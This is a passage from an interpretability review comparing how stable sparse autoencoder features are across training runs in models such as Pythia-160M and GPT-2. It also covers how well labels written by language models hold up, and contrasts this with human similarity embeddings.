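| Study | Network | Features | What counts as agreement | Result |
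|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | one-to-one match, cosine of 0.7 or more in encoder and decoder | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | the same | 30% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | the same | 0.81 |
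| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | best decoder match of 0.7 or more | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | best decoder match of 0.7 or more in both other runs | 64% with 64 active features, 3% with 256 |

Two features matched at a cosine of 0.7 can still differ noticeably, because their directions are about 46 degrees apart. The match is very unlikely to be chance, though, since random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

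Song and colleagues present their average cosine of 0.80 as a reply to the pessimism that followed Paulo and Belrose's result. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared, and Song and colleagues didn't require the encoders to agree. They also used half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as the number of features grows. In addition, they used a different layer and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Song and colleagues do show that careful training helps, and that features which are active more often agree better, with the average cosine rising from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

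Studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders with a penalty were more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse, which they attribute partly to the many rarely active features in the autoencoders with a penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, with about 62 active features, 81% of the features in the autoencoder with a penalty were stable, but it explained less of the variance than TopK (83% compared with 89%).

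Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs, a count missing from the SPoSE refits. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Longer training reduced the share that almost never reappeared to about 8%, where it levelled off after ten billion tokens.

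The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions of the next token. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing them still did much less damage than removing the stable features.

The unstable features lay mostly in a part of the activation space that was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often find the same subspace but represent it with different axes. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 known features in a shared plane. These reappeared about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared nearly every time. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a direction's squared length on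 average. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Lim and colleagues used a classifier to predict from a single run which features would return in other runs. Given one feature that matched in both other runs and one that matched in neither, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowded features returned more often than isolated ones, although the team had expected crowded regions to leave more room for rotation. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they were not merely neighbours of the true counterpart.

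The collapse to 3% with 256 active features may have a partly mathematical cause. The spark condition requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, and Pythia-70M has 512 activations, so this is possible only for $k$ up to 256. Another problem was that only 21% of the features were active often enough to be measured reliably. About 16% of these were stable.

Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can have the same directions in every run and still code the same activations differently. In Pythia-160M, two runs shared only about 23 of the 40 features active on each token, with an average cosine of 0.81 between matched directions. A researcher who compares only directions will therefore overestimate how similarly two runs code a particular token. This problem can't arise in a similarity embedding, which has no separate decoder.

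Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders have nearly the same directions and codes if both reconstruct their inputs well, the features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the combinations of features vary enough. Allowing negative strengths raised the number of shared features to about 31 of 40. Non-negative codes often need two features with opposite directions where one signed feature would be enough. An encoder that took several steps to compute each code gave the best reconstruction in Pythia-160M, but the least stable directions and codes.

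### Labels that language models write and score

Labelling 32,768 features by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models write the labels. They run the network on a large amount of text, record where each feature is active, and show a language model some passages where it is active, with the active tokens marked. The model writes a short description of the feature. To score the description, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the feature.

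This is called detection scoring. For each feature, Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages where it was active and 100 where it wasn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The labels scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8. Unlike most of the naming studies with people, this procedure tests the label itself on examples the labeller hasn't seen.

Features that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some well-labelled features had no counterpart in another run. The label for one such feature, abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a label about short strings of letters inside longer words. A good label therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

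Labels differ between stable and unstable features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the labels of matched features were. The average rating was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs, though each average covers only 20 pairs.

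Detection scores can miss absorption. If a feature labelled "starts with S" does not activate on "short", the error appears only if the sample of non-activating passages includes "short". If one in a thousand non-activating passages contains an absorbed word, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Testers could instead search for passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

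Researchers could also report the score separately for weak and strong activations. A label based on the strongest examples may fail for weaker ones, as "metallic" did in the earlier example with the glass vase and the pearl. If the test uses only the strongest passages, the score won't reflect these failures.

The choice of text can mislead in a similar way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one data set often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme in another data set. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). A label that fits the top sentences of one data set may therefore describe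 the data set as much as the neuron. The labels for SPoSE's dimensions could have the same problem, since they are all based on objects from the THINGS collection.

Even a network that has learned nothing can yield features with good labels. Heap and colleagues showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and found that features from the random network could still have high detection scores, but few were stable from run to run.

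One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own activations, so a feature for the word "percent" can have an accurate label even though it reflects the text and not anything the network has learned. The scores in this control may therefore be correct, but they only measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Researchers need other evidence that the feature is part of what the network learned.

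A similar control would be useful for embeddings. Mahner and colleagues could repeat their naming study with an untrained image network. If people named its dimensions just as readily, the names would be weak evidence of what training had added.

Interventions can test whether the network uses a feature, which detection scores can't do. In the experiment with "short", they revealed an effect missing from the feature's label. Nelson and colleagues used two standard intervention tests. In one, they set a concept's features to zero and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. In the other, they removed features that carried a misleading cue and checked whether a classifier stopped relying on it. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that its label is complete or that it is the only direction that would have that effect.

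### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Nelson and colleagues' results give this view some support, because the more stable autoencoder was less useful in their test. Allowing negative strengths made the codes in Pythia-160M much more stable, but the standard TopK version was better at removing misleading cues, scoring 0.38 against 0.33. However, the test sets features to zero, which may favour codes where zero means that a concept is absent.

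For many purposes, a researcher needs only one feature that works. Someone who wants to make a model write more formally can look for a feature that has this effect when strengthened, and test it on new prompts. It doesn't matter if another run would have divided the activations differently. Features can also give researchers hypotheses to check by other means, for example that a model treats legal citations in a special way.

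A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another training run might find one. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. The same problem affects attempts to count or list all of a model's concepts.

Monitoring a model with a single feature is also risky, even if the feature is stable. If more specific features have absorbed some of a general feature's cases, the general feature will miss those cases, and the same gaps may return in every run because the sparsity objective favours them. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no autoencoder feature recognized first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the activations for that purpose.

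Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if it is stable, because researchers can then reuse labels and check one another's findings. We agree when the decomposition is used to support claims about how a model works. If an explanation involves five features and two of them disappear in the next run, other researchers can't easily test it.

Pooling several runs may yield more stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the distinct features from many autoencoders, initialized new autoencoders with the features that recurred most often, and trained them briefly. The new autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones and contained more stable features. Researchers could pool the dimensions from repeated SPoSE fits in the same way, though any bias shared by all the runs would remain.

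### Interventions and human raters

Researchers can set a feature inside a network to zero, run the same text again and compare the outputs, but they can't remove "metallic" from a person's mind and have them judge a trumpet again. Instructions to attend to colour or ignore material come closest, but people may not follow them fully, and the instructions name the property being tested. Researchers can also retrain a network or replace it with a random one, and neither control is possible with people.

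Labels for dimensions of similarity embeddings are easier to check independently than labels for network features. People can say whether a spoon is made of metal without seeing its value on the fitted dimension, so their answers don't depend on the embedding model. For network features, language models often both write the labels and judge them. If the writer and the judge associate the same wrong cue with a label, the label may score well despite being wrong.

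People could score the labels of network features too. With 200 passages per feature and one reader per passage, scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 3.3 million judgments, which is fewer than the number of odd-one-out judgments in the 2023 THINGS data.
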